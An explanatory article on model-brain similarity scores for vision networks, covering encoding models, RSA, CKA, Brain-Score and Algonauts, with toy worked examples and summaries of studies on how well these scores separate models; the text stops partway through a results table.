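# Ranking vision models by their similarity to visual cortex: how well the scores tell models apart

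## What model-brain similarity scores are

A model-brain similarity score is a single number that measures how closely an artificial neural network's responses to a set of pictures match the brain's recorded responses to the same pictures. Most of the networks are image classifiers, trained to name the object in a photograph. They interest neuroscientists because they are the leading class of candidate models for how primates recognise objects, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019). There are now hundreds of candidates, and researchers usually choose between them by ranking their scores.

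### Recordings from the brain and activations from a network

The relevant part of the brain is the ventral stream, a chain of areas in visual cortex called V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Scientists have traditionally described V1 in terms of edges and the later areas in terms of textures, curves and faces (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020, *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*). The format of the information changes along the stream. The retina already contains everything needed to tell a dog from a car, but it takes several nonlinear stages before another group of neurons could read the category off directly (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017, *Representational models*). In IT, the category is in this readable form. Analysts usually treat one area at a time and call it a region of interest (ROI).

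Three kinds of recording supply most of the data. Electrodes in a monkey's cortex pick up the electrical spikes of single neurons or small clusters with millisecond timing, but only at a few places. The recordings behind the 2019 version of the Brain-Score ranking came from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works in humans without surgery. It measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a lag of seconds, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The human data that *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) uses for scoring have voxels 1.8 mm wide, each containing on the order of a hundred thousand neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields of active neurons. Its timing is as fine as that of electrodes, but each sensor blends signals from a wide stretch of cortex. The analysis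 treats each neuron, electrode site or voxel as one recorded unit.

In the network, an image passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of artificial neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as the matrix of these activations, with one row per image and one column per artificial neuron. The columns are the model features. A late stage of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 features for each image.

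For P images, Q recorded units and M model features, the features form a P × M matrix X and the responses form a P × Q matrix Y. Every score discussed below is a function of these two matrices.

### Five images, three voxels, one layer

This toy example uses invented numbers, with P = 5, Q = 3 and, to keep the arithmetic short, a layer with only M = 2 features.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
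|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bus | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Tree | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

One family of scores asks whether the features predict the voxels. An encoding model treats each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the features and estimates the weights by regression, usually with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, the commonest version, subtracts the mean from each column and then computes

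$$\hat{W} = (X^{T}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{T}Y$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The penalty matters more than it may seem. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that it amounts to a prior assumption about how the weights are distributed, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. Without the penalty, any layer with as many independent features as there are images fits the training data perfectly, whatever those features are, so regression could not tell two such layers apart. With 200,704 features and a few thousand images, nearly every real layer is in that position.

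The test is prediction on images that the fit did not use. Hold out the tree, set λ = 1, and fit voxel 1 on the other four images. The weights come out at 0.85 for feature 1 and −0.11 for feature 2, and the prediction for the tree is 3.79, against a measured 3. Repeat with each image held out in turn and every voxel has five predictions $\hat{y}_{iq}$ to set beside its five measurements $y_{iq}$. Their correlation is the voxel's encoding accuracy:

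$$r_q = \frac{\sum_i (y_{iq}-\bar{y}_q)(\hat{y}_{iq}-\bar{\hat{y}}_q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_{iq}-\bar{y}_q)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_{iq}-\bar{\hat{y}}_q)^2}}$$

In the toy data, r is 0.90 for voxel 1, 0.35 for voxel 2 and 0.76 for voxel 3. The median, 0.76, is the layer's score for the region. Images are held out because r can be much higher when the regression is tested on images it was fitted to. For voxel 2, r rises from 0.35 to 0.87 when all five images go into the fit. Some researchers report R², the share of variance explained, instead of r. R² drops when the predictions have the wrong pattern or the wrong size, while r does not depend on their size.

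The other family of scores never maps features onto voxels at all. The motive is that nobody knows which artificial neuron should correspond to which voxel, a difficulty that *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) set out to avoid. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) asks instead which pictures each system treats as alike. For every pair of images i and j it computes how far apart the two response patterns lie, and it collects the answers in a P × P table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). A frequent choice of dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between the two patterns:

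$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(y_i, y_j)$$

where $y_i$ is row i of Y. In 2014 *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used this distance to compare models with IT on 96 images, half of them of animate things. With only two features, though, a correlation between patterns can only be +1 or −1, so the toy case uses the squared Euclidean distance, $\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2$. In the table below, the entries above the diagonal come from the layer and those below it from the voxels.

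| | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 34 | 41 | 13 |
| Cat | 6 | 0 | 32 | 45 | 17 |
| Car | 30 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Bus | 42 | 34 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| Tree | 17 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 0 |

The dog and the cat are the closest pair in both the layer and the voxels. There are small differences among the larger dissimilarities, where the item nearest to the bus is the car in the layer but the tree in the voxels. The RSA score is the correlation between the ten numbers above the diagonal and the ten below. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities, because fMRI may distort the distances between neural patterns nonlinearly. Spearman's rank correlation here is 0.94.

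Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into deep learning to compare networks with one another, and neuroscientists have since used it on brain data. With the column means removed, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y \rVert_F}$$

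where the double bars with subscript F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of features with voxels, since it sums the squared products of every feature column with every voxel column. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it is also a comparison of images. The same number results from taking the inner product of every pair of images in X, doing likewise in Y, and multiplying the two tables entry by entry. CKA therefore does what RSA does, with inner products in place of distances. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that the two coincide under certain conditions, when RSA corrects for the dependence between the entries of its table. In the toy case the numerator is 1,049 and the two terms below it are 37.2 and 30.0, which gives 0.94.

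RSA and CKA give the same score here by coincidence. The similarity score of 0.94 and the prediction score of 0.76 are not on comparable scales, so they don't show that the layer does better at similarity than at prediction. With so few images and voxels, the RSA and CKA formulas are also biased, but corrected estimators exist.

### From a layer's score to a ranking

A network has dozens or hundreds of layers, while the ventral stream has only a few areas, so researchers have to choose which layer to compare with each area. They usually test every layer and keep the one that scores highest. Kubilius and colleagues did this for most of the networks they tested, but they assigned the four parts of their own network, CORnet-S, to V1, V2, V4 and IT in advance.

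Their paper describes in full how Brain-Score was computed in 2019. Monkeys saw 2,560 images, each an object pasted on an unrelated background, for 100 milliseconds each, and the response was the average firing between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. The researchers compressed each model layer to 1,000 dimensions and mapped it to each recording site with partial least squares, a regression that uses a small number of combined features, here 25. They fitted the mapping on 90% of the images and tested it on the other 10%, repeated this for ten splits, and took the median correlation over sites. The overall score was the unweighted mean of the V4 score, the IT score, a score for the timing of IT responses, and a score for matching the errors people make when they name objects.

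Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*, it is now an open platform that MIT runs with the Swiss university EPFL, with dozens of datasets and a branch for language models. Researchers upload a model and the platform scores it on every benchmark, which is a dataset with a fixed way of scoring models against it. According to *Benchmarks*, part of Brain-Score's documentation, the platform divides each raw score by a noise ceiling, the best score a perfect model could expect given the noise in the data, so a raw score of 0.8 with a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 1.

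The scores are then averaged with equal weights, but those that vary more across models have more influence on the ranking. If a hundred models all score between 0.45 and 0.50 on the neural benchmarks but between 0.2 and 0.8 on behaviour, the order of their means will mostly follow their behavioural scores. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models that had scores on 69 Brain-Score benchmarks and found that behaviour accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score, while neural predictivity accounted for only about 33%. The average correlation between neural and behavioural scores was just 0.198. For readers interested in cortex, the scores for each area are therefore more useful than the overall score. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that any weighting would be arbitrary for the time being, and chose equal weights as a neutral option.

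The Algonauts Project, a competition held every second year since 2019, instead ranks systems that teams build to predict human brain responses, which need not be existing vision networks. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) describes how the competition moved from still images and short videos to long films with sound. In 2025 the teams had to predict fMRI responses in 1,000 parcels covering the whole brain in each of four people. The training data were unusually large, with almost 80 hours of recording per person according to *Community Event* (2025), a page from CCN, the conference that hosted the results. The organisers chose the winners on material unlike the training films, which guards against rewarding systems that have only learned the quirks of one set of stimuli.

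### Predicting responses and explaining them

The winner in 2025 was *TRIBE*, which combines pretrained text, audio and video networks and trains another network to predict fMRI responses from their features. Only the accuracy of its predictions matters for the competition. Accuracy is also what matters for BERG's *brainscore vision*, part of a software package that lets researchers generate simulated neural responses from hundreds of Brain-Score models. Such a tool is just as useful for planning an experiment, or for finding images that strongly activate a particular neuron, if the network inside it works quite unlike a brain.

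*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) started from the premise that the networks functionally most similar to the brain will contain mechanisms most like the brain's. On this view, a network is a hypothesis about how vision works, and its score is evidence for that hypothesis. The 2020 paper therefore requires more of models than prediction alone would: they must take pixels as input, consist only of neuron-like parts, specify which layer corresponds to which brain area, and be able to attempt the tasks the subjects performed.

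Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte identify a gap in the inference from a high score to the hypothesis. A regression with a penalty tests the distribution of responses that the features and the prior on the weights jointly imply, and quite different feature sets, each with a suitable prior, can imply the same distribution. A model may therefore score highest because of something it shares with models built on other principles. *System identification of neural systems* raises this concern in its subtitle, which asks whether we would know if we had got it right.

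Schrimpf and colleagues respond by using many benchmarks. A wrong model may match one experiment by luck or flexible fitting, but matching every experiment on every area, as well as behaviour, should be harder. This seems right, though it works only if the benchmarks penalise wrong models. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) add in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a ranking only compares the models entered, so the best of them may still be poor. They want researchers to report how well one individual's brain predicts another's alongside the models' scores, to provide a standard that doesn't depend on which models are entered.

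### When a measure tells models apart

Both uses depend on the scores separating models that differ, which is harder than ranking them, since any unequal scores can be ranked. A measure discriminates between two models on a given dataset if the difference between their scores is larger than the uncertainty in that difference, recurs in new data, and reflects a real difference in how the models relate to the brain.

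The toy case shows how easily the uncertainty condition fails. Suppose a second scan gives the same responses, except that the tree evokes 2 instead of 3 in voxel 2 and 4 instead of 5 in voxel 3. The RSA score falls from 0.94 to 0.81, although the layer is unchanged and only two of the fifteen measurements moved, each by one unit. A gap of 0.1 between two layers would mean little on data like these, unless the noise moved both scores together.

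New data can mean new recorded units, new images or new individuals, and a ranking may hold up under one of these changes but not another. Kubilius and colleagues checked against new data in two ways. In the first check, different monkeys saw 640 of the original images. In the second, different monkeys saw 1,600 new greyscale photographs, which were very unlike the original images of pasted objects. The recordings in the second check were so noisy that the researchers kept only 86 of 288 neurons.

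A large, repeatable difference in scores can still be irrelevant to the question being asked. A layer with more features gives a regression more predictors, and may outscore a smaller layer for that reason on every dataset. Measures can also miss differences because, as Klabunde and colleagues explain, no measure can separate representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. For example, rotating a layer's features changes neither its Euclidean RDM nor its CKA score. This is a defect only if the rotation matters to the question.

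*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) scored a broad family of current vision models against human fMRI responses to natural videos and found that very different models reached comparable scores. The paper takes this as a sign that the usual benchmarks are poor at telling models apart. That may be right, but the models might also have become similar in the respects that matter for predicting cortex because they learned from similar pictures. Either explanation would produce near-equal scores.

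## How far apart vision models score on real recordings

Large comparisons of vision models usually find near-equal scores, both on still images and on the videos in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. How close the scores are depends on which models researchers include and how much fitting to brain data they allow. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) varied both on a single set of recordings.

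### Nine networks, before and after fitting

Storrs and colleagues used nine image classifiers that other researchers had published between 2012 and 2018. All were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of an image, and all had learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million, into 1,000 categories. They ranged from 1.2 million to 138 million adjustable weights and from 8 to 201 layers. The most accurate network left the right label out of its top five guesses for 4.9% of images, about as often as people do, and the least accurate did so for 20.9%.

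The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places in an fMRI scanner. With P = 62, each person's RDM for IT has 1,891 dissimilarities. A network's score was the Spearman correlation between its RDM and a person's, averaged over people.

Storrs and colleagues scored four versions of each network, with trained or random weights and before or after fitting its features to human IT. To fit a layer, they found the 100 directions along which its responses to 3,020 other photographs varied most (its first 100 principal components). They computed an RDM for each direction, then used regression to choose non-negative weights that brought the weighted sum of these RDMs as close as possible to the human RDM. A second regression weighted the layers. The unfitted versions went through only the second regression, so the features within each layer kept their original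 proportions. The researchers computed every score on images and people not used in the regressions.

Noise in the recordings limited even a perfect model to a squared correlation of about 0.16. The table gives the average share of this limit that the nine networks reached.

| | Features unfitted | Features fitted to IT |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained weights | about 0.20 | 0.48 |

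Training and fitting each brought a modest gain on their own, and together they brought more than twice the gain of either. Storrs and colleagues conclude that learning to classify objects gives a network features that matter for IT, but in the wrong proportions. A network might have detectors for edges at every angle and still devote most of its units to one angle. Fitting can correct the proportions, but it can't add features the network lacks.

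Fitting also narrowed the gaps between networks. The researchers considered a gap meaningful if it exceeded the variation in how well people's RDMs predict one another's. Of the 36 pairs of trained networks, 8 differed by more than this before fitting and none did afterwards. In V1 the count fell from 10 to none. The order of the networks also changed. MobileNet-v2 had the lowest score with random weights and unfitted features, and the highest once trained and fitted. Neither depth nor accuracy at naming objects predicted a network's score, though a comparison of only nine networks could easily miss a moderate relationship.

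The count of zero is weaker evidence for equality than it seems. Each round of testing used 12 images, which give only 66 pairs, and Storrs and colleagues caution that the variation among people includes considerable measurement noise. Noise increases that variation, so a difference between two networks could matter and still fall within it. The researchers also had only one trained copy of each architecture, so some of the gaps before fitting may come from the random initial weights.

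### Pretrained collections and controlled training

Later comparisons are much larger because anyone can now download hundreds of pretrained vision models. These models differ in many ways at once, however. Suppose a vision transformer trained on two billion captioned web pictures outscores a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. (A transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which to combine, whereas a convolutional network starts with filters that each cover only neighbouring points.) The cause could be the architecture, the number of pictures, their content or the captions. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, give this as one reason why nobody has settled what makes a network resemble the brain.

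One remedy is to compare groups of models that differ in one property while other factors stay constant. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) did this with 224 varied models, using over 1.8 billion regressions and 50,300 representational similarity analyses. The available models limit how far this matching can go.

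The other remedy is to train the models oneself. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 models, nearly all as image classifiers. They used six architecture families, including ResNets, vision transformers and the recurrent CORnet-S, and varied the width and depth of some. They trained each model on ImageNet, on EcoSet (1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, chosen to reflect the objects that people encounter) or on a subset of one of these with as few as one image per category. For some of the subsets they trained three copies starting from different random weights, which Storrs and colleagues could not do. They scored every model on Brain-Score's macaque recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on its benchmark of object recognition behaviour, relative to the best possible score on each.

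Raugel and colleagues trained eight variants of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They trained five of them, ranging from 21 million to 7 billion weights, on the same 1.7 billion photographs. They trained the other three, which shared an architecture with 300 million weights, on 10 million images each, using everyday photographs for one, satellite pictures for another and microscope pictures of cells for the third. They compared all eight with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, and with MEG recordings from four people.

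Controlled comparisons cover a narrower range of models and training data. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may hold only for DINOv3, and the largest runs of Gokce and Schrimpf used about a million images, which is few by current standards. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, combined the two approaches. They scored the same suite of 600 models on eight sets of recordings, from single macaque neurons to human EEG (electrodes on the scalp). They fitted curves relating a model's score to the scale of its training, and checked the curves against 12 pretrained models, some trained on over two billion images. The pretrained models followed the curves, which suggests that the trends aren't limited to the controlled suite.

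### Training, images and amount of data

Trained networks score higher than random ones almost everywhere. For the 7-billion-weight DINOv3, Raugel and colleagues measured an encoding accuracy of 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it. These values are low because they are raw correlations averaged over voxels, some of them in prefrontal cortex. The best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half of its final value after about 2% of training.

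However, an untrained network can't serve as a zero point, because its score depends on its architecture. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, ResNets and EfficientNets, which are fully convolutional, matched macaque cortex fairly well before training. Vision transformers started lower and needed far more images to catch up. The gap between trained and untrained networks therefore varies by architecture, because some architectures have built into them part of what others must learn.

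Conwell and colleagues found that the choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well models predicted the brain. In line with this, among three DINOv3 variants that differ only in their training images, the one trained on everyday photographs scored higher than the satellite and cell variants in most regions, from V1 to prefrontal cortex. All three improved with training, though, so some of what a network learns from cell images also helps predict how people respond to everyday photographs. The differences are smaller among more ordinary collections. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that, as the number of training images grows, scores would level off at 0.48 for ImageNet-like images and at 0.50 for EcoSet. Models trained on Places365, a specialised collection, scored below both curves.

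For the amount of training, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to the scores of all their models. If C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, the average score S over the four cortical areas follows

$$S_{\text{cortex}} = 0.48 - 0.55\left(\frac{C}{10^{13}}\right)^{-0.16}$$

and the score for behaviour follows

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\left(\frac{C}{10^{13}}\right)^{-0.06}$$

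The leading number in each formula is the limit that the curve approaches, where 1 is the best possible score. Ten times more training multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 10^−0.16, or 0.69, for cortex, and by 10^−0.06, or 0.87, for behaviour. The cortex curve approaches its limit faster, but that limit is low. Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, the score rises from 0.39 to 0.42 for cortex and from 0.30 to 0.39 for behaviour. At 10^20 operations, behaviour overtakes cortex, with 0.47 against 0.44.

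The figure of 0.48 is thus an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Within those scales, each tenfold increase in training raises the cortical score only slightly. Two models that differ tenfold in training may therefore score only 0.03 apart on cortex, and the behavioural benchmark will separate them much better. That wider separation helps explain why behaviour has so much influence on Brain-Score's overall order.

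Scaling improved models' match to IT most, V4 less, and V2 and V1 least, so IT recordings are more likely to show a difference between a small and a large training run. Raugel and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, with larger models gaining mainly in prefrontal regions and little in V1 and V2.

### Architecture and size

Conwell and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were constant. So did models with quite different objectives, such as learning from images alone and learning to match images with captions. Architecture does matter when training images are scarce. On the eight datasets of Gokce and colleagues, CORnet-S scored high after very little training, when vision transformers were still far behind. The gap narrowed as the training sets grew, and some transformers passed CORnet-S at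 the largest scales, so the ranking of architectures can change with scale.

Size brings steady but small gains. Four of the DINOv3 variants differ only in the number of weights:

| Variant | Weights | Mean encoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Raugel and colleagues report p < 0.001 for these differences, and the scores rise with model size. But a fiftyfold increase in weights adds only 0.011, and the step from Large to Giant, which takes the most computation of the three, adds the least. The 0.09 they give for their 7-billion-weight model is lower than the Small variant's score, but the two figures come from different analyses and probably should not be put on one scale. Gokce and Schrimpf reach a similar view of size from their own suite. With the full training set,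 enlarging the network would raise the score to a limit of about 0.44, below what more images could achieve. They estimate that the best use of ten times more computation is about five times more images and only twice the weights.

Changes in the analysis can produce differences at least this large. In the 2026 experiments, a small vision transformer averaged 0.529 over all recordings and a large one 0.539. In a separate test, Gokce and colleagues changed only the mapping from features to brain responses. Replacing a linear regression for each person with a more elaborate mapping that shares most of its parameters across people raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.527, and the score on the macaque recordings with the most images from 0.801 to 0.846. Two laboratories using different mappings could easily disagree by more than the gap between the small and large transformers, so scores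 from different papers can't be combined into one ranking.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and the match to IT

For some years, networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting responses in IT, so neuroscientists could hope that progress in computer vision would also give them better models of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has ended and even reversed. On Brain-Score's IT recordings, the match improved with accuracy up to about 70% on ImageNet, where the best models explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond 70%, the best scores declined as accuracy rose.

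To check this, Linsley and colleagues used other IT recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images, and hundreds of models from a public library called TIMM. All these models had the same final training on ImageNet. 111 were as accurate as people and 4 were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Accuracy and training set size explained the differences in scores among the less accurate models, but nothing they tested explained the differences among the more accurate ones, including the number of weights, the training data and the type of architecture.

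Their explanation is that the newest models rely on strategies that primates don't use. They had asked people in an online game to mark the parts of photographs that help identify the object, and they compared these marks with the parts that most influenced each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy up to a point, then dropped sharply as networks came to rely on features such as background textures and even labels in the picture. Training networks to use the regions people had marked significantly improved their match to IT. So some changes in training can still improve the score after extra scale has stopped doing so.

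The claim that the old trend has stalled seems well supported, since Gokce and Schrimpf also found that the match to cortex levels off as accuracy rises. It is less certain that the trend has reversed. Over the eight datasets of 2026, Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers still had slightly higher average scores, and that the gains shrank at the top but the scores did not fall. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, and a handful of unusual models can bend such a line. As in any pretrained collection, their most accurate models also tend to be large and to have learned from web-scale data, so accuracy itself may not be responsible for the decline. The two groups used different recordings as well, and a decline confined to IT could disappear in an average over many areas and kinds of recording.

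### Shared representations or insensitive measures

When models tie, they may really have come to represent images in the same way, or they may differ in ways the measure cannot register. The best evidence for shared representations comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, who compared networks with one another as well as with the brain. They split the responses of each network layer into its principal components, the independent directions along which the responses vary, and called each one a dimension. Then they tried to predict a dimension d from the features of each of k other networks in turn. The universality of the dimension is the median accuracy of these predictions:

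$$U_d = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \ldots, r_{d,k})$$

A dimension scores close to 1 if every other network also has it, and close to 0 if only its own network does. They measured brain similarity the same way, but predicted the dimension from each of eight people's fMRI responses to 872 photographs and took the mean accuracy.

Chen and Bonner measured how widely networks shared each of over 200,000 dimensions and how similar each dimension was to the brain. The dimensions came from 20 copies of one network that started from different random weights, 19 networks with different architectures, 9 with different training tasks, and 20 untrained networks. Most dimensions were neither widely shared nor brain-like. The few that were widely shared were by far the most brain-like, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.61 for the copies, 0.65 for the architectures and 0.68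 for the tasks. Hardly any dimension was both brain-like and specific to one design. Researchers would hope to find such dimensions if a particular architecture or task had captured something special about vision. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these were much less brain-like.

Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. If so few dimensions account for the score, and nearly all trained networks have them, we should expect ties. Chen and Bonner's pictures of these dimensions suggest that they encode both simple image statistics and meaning, but *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they reflect object categories or perceptual properties such as edges and colours.

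Conwell and colleagues suspect the measures instead. Many of their models scored similarly high even though the underlying representations clearly varied, and they suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible and allow too much reshaping of a model's features before the comparison. The results of Storrs and colleagues fit this explanation, since the gaps between networks were larger before such reshaping than after it.

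But flexibility can't be the whole explanation. Gokce and colleagues found that scores level off under other measures as well as under linear prediction. Their measures included RSA and CKA, which in their basic form don't fit any parameters to brain data. Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis using one-to-one matching of dimensions, without regression, and the pattern remained.

The two explanations can both be true. Networks may share a few strong dimensions and differ in thousands of weak ones, and a measure that gives most weight to the strong ones will score the networks about equally. RSA with Euclidean distances behaves like this because the directions with the largest variance contribute most to the distances. Universal dimensions tend to have high variance. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's variance, the correlation between universality and brain similarity fell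 from 0.61 to 0.29, so variance accounts for much of the relationship but not all of it.

Whether the weak dimensions matter depends on whether visual cortex has them too, which is hard to tell from fMRI responses to 872 photographs. A dimension that the brain uses, but that changes little across these photographs, would be hard to predict from noisy voxels and would look as if only the network had it. Chen and Bonner also kept only each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image. This discards information about position, so their results could not show differences in how architectures handle it.

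Some ties arise more simply, because averaging across recordings hides differences between models. Gokce and colleagues compared a ResNet that they had trained to resist deliberately misleading images with Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text. The two models' overall scores were close, but the ResNet did best on recordings dominated by early visual areas, and Qwen3-VL did best on the fMRI and MEG data, which the researchers link to higher areas.

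## Choosing a similarity measure, and how far the measures agree

Two networks can tie on one measure and differ clearly on another, because every measure ignores some differences between the systems it compares. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences between a network and a brain should count. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages, and CKA alone has at least 12 versions. Most commonly used measures belong to a few types, which differ in how much they allow a network's features to be recombined.

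### What each measure treats as the same

Soft matching allows the least. It pairs single features with single recorded units and averages the correlations of the pairs. If there are more units than features, or fewer, each feature can divide its weight among several units. With $C_{mq}$ as the correlation between feature m and unit q across the images, the score is

$$\max_{T}\sum_{m,q} T_{mq}\,C_{mq}$$

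where the weights $T_{mq}$ are never negative, each feature's weights add up to 1/M and each unit's add up to 1/Q. Renumbering the features leaves this score unchanged. So does rescaling any one of them, because correlations don't depend on scale. Mixing two features into new ones does change it. Soft matching therefore shows whether the network's single units are tuned like single units in the brain. That question suits electrode recordings better than fMRI, where each voxel pools many neurons.

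Procrustes alignment lets features mix, but only through a rotation or reflection. After subtracting the column means and scaling both matrices to the same Frobenius norm, it finds the rotation or reflection R that minimizes the distance between them, $\min_R \lVert Y - XR \rVert_F$. If the column counts M and Q differ, columns of zeros fill out the narrower matrix. Rotations and reflections preserve every distance and angle between images, so Procrustes shows whether two systems arrange the images in the same shape, regardless of which units encode it.

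RSA and CKA, which compare which images the two systems treat as alike, are also unaffected by rotation, and they require no fitting. For RSA, though, the choice of distance matters. If the distance is one minus the correlation between patterns, RSA is unaffected by how strongly an image drives the units overall, but it is no longer strictly invariant to rotation, because a rotation can change a pattern's mean across units.

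Linear prediction allows the most recombining of a model's features. Without a penalty on the weights, any invertible linear change to the features (rotating, stretching or mixing them) leaves the predictions unchanged. Linear prediction therefore shows whether a layer contains the information that drives a recorded unit, in a form that a weighted sum can read out. With a ridge penalty, rotating the features still changes nothing, but shrinking a feature means it needs a larger weight, which the penalty discourages. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also ignores invertible linear changes to the recorded units, because it looks for the best-correlated weighted sums of the features and of the recorded units.

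The table illustrates the differences by comparing the toy layer of two features and five images with altered copies of itself. RSA again uses squared Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation, and linear prediction has no penalty.

| Change to the copy | Soft matching | Procrustes | RSA | CKA | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45° | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
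| Multiply feature 1 by ten | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 |

The measures can't be put in a single order from strict to lenient. Soft matching penalises the rotation, which doesn't affect the other measures, but it is as insensitive to the stretch as linear prediction. Linear prediction also depends on which representation is used to predict the other. If the copy keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2, the original predicts the copy perfectly, but the copy predicts feature 2 with a correlation of only 0.79.

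There is another way to see what the scores mean, in terms of what other neurons could read out from a population. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, take an arbitrary target, one number per image, and find the weights w that best read it out from X and the weights v that best read it out from Y, with a penalty on the size of the weights. Averaged over random targets, the agreement between the two readouts is exactly CKA:

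$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw, Yv\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw, Xw\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\langle Yv, Yv\rangle}}$$

Penalizing the readout's activity instead of its weights gives CCA. Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts. The reverse holds only when the representations have low effective dimensionality, meaning that a few directions carry most of the variance. Procrustes is therefore the stricter measure. Cloos and colleagues also found numerically that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but CKA could be high when Procrustes was not.

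### Telling families of networks apart

Strictness should help a measure to separate models, and Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether it does. They used no brain data. They compared 35 networks with one another, all trained on ImageNet, and sorted them into six families: convolutional networks and vision transformers, each trained with or without labels, plus two hybrid designs called ConvNeXt and Swin. For every pair of networks they computed each measure on the last layer before the output, using 50 images from each ImageNet class. Then they asked how well the scores of pairs within a family stood apart from the scores of pairs across families. Their main statistic was d-prime, the gap between the two averages in units of the typical standard deviation:

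$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

They also computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pair within a family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair across families. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | d-prime | AUC |
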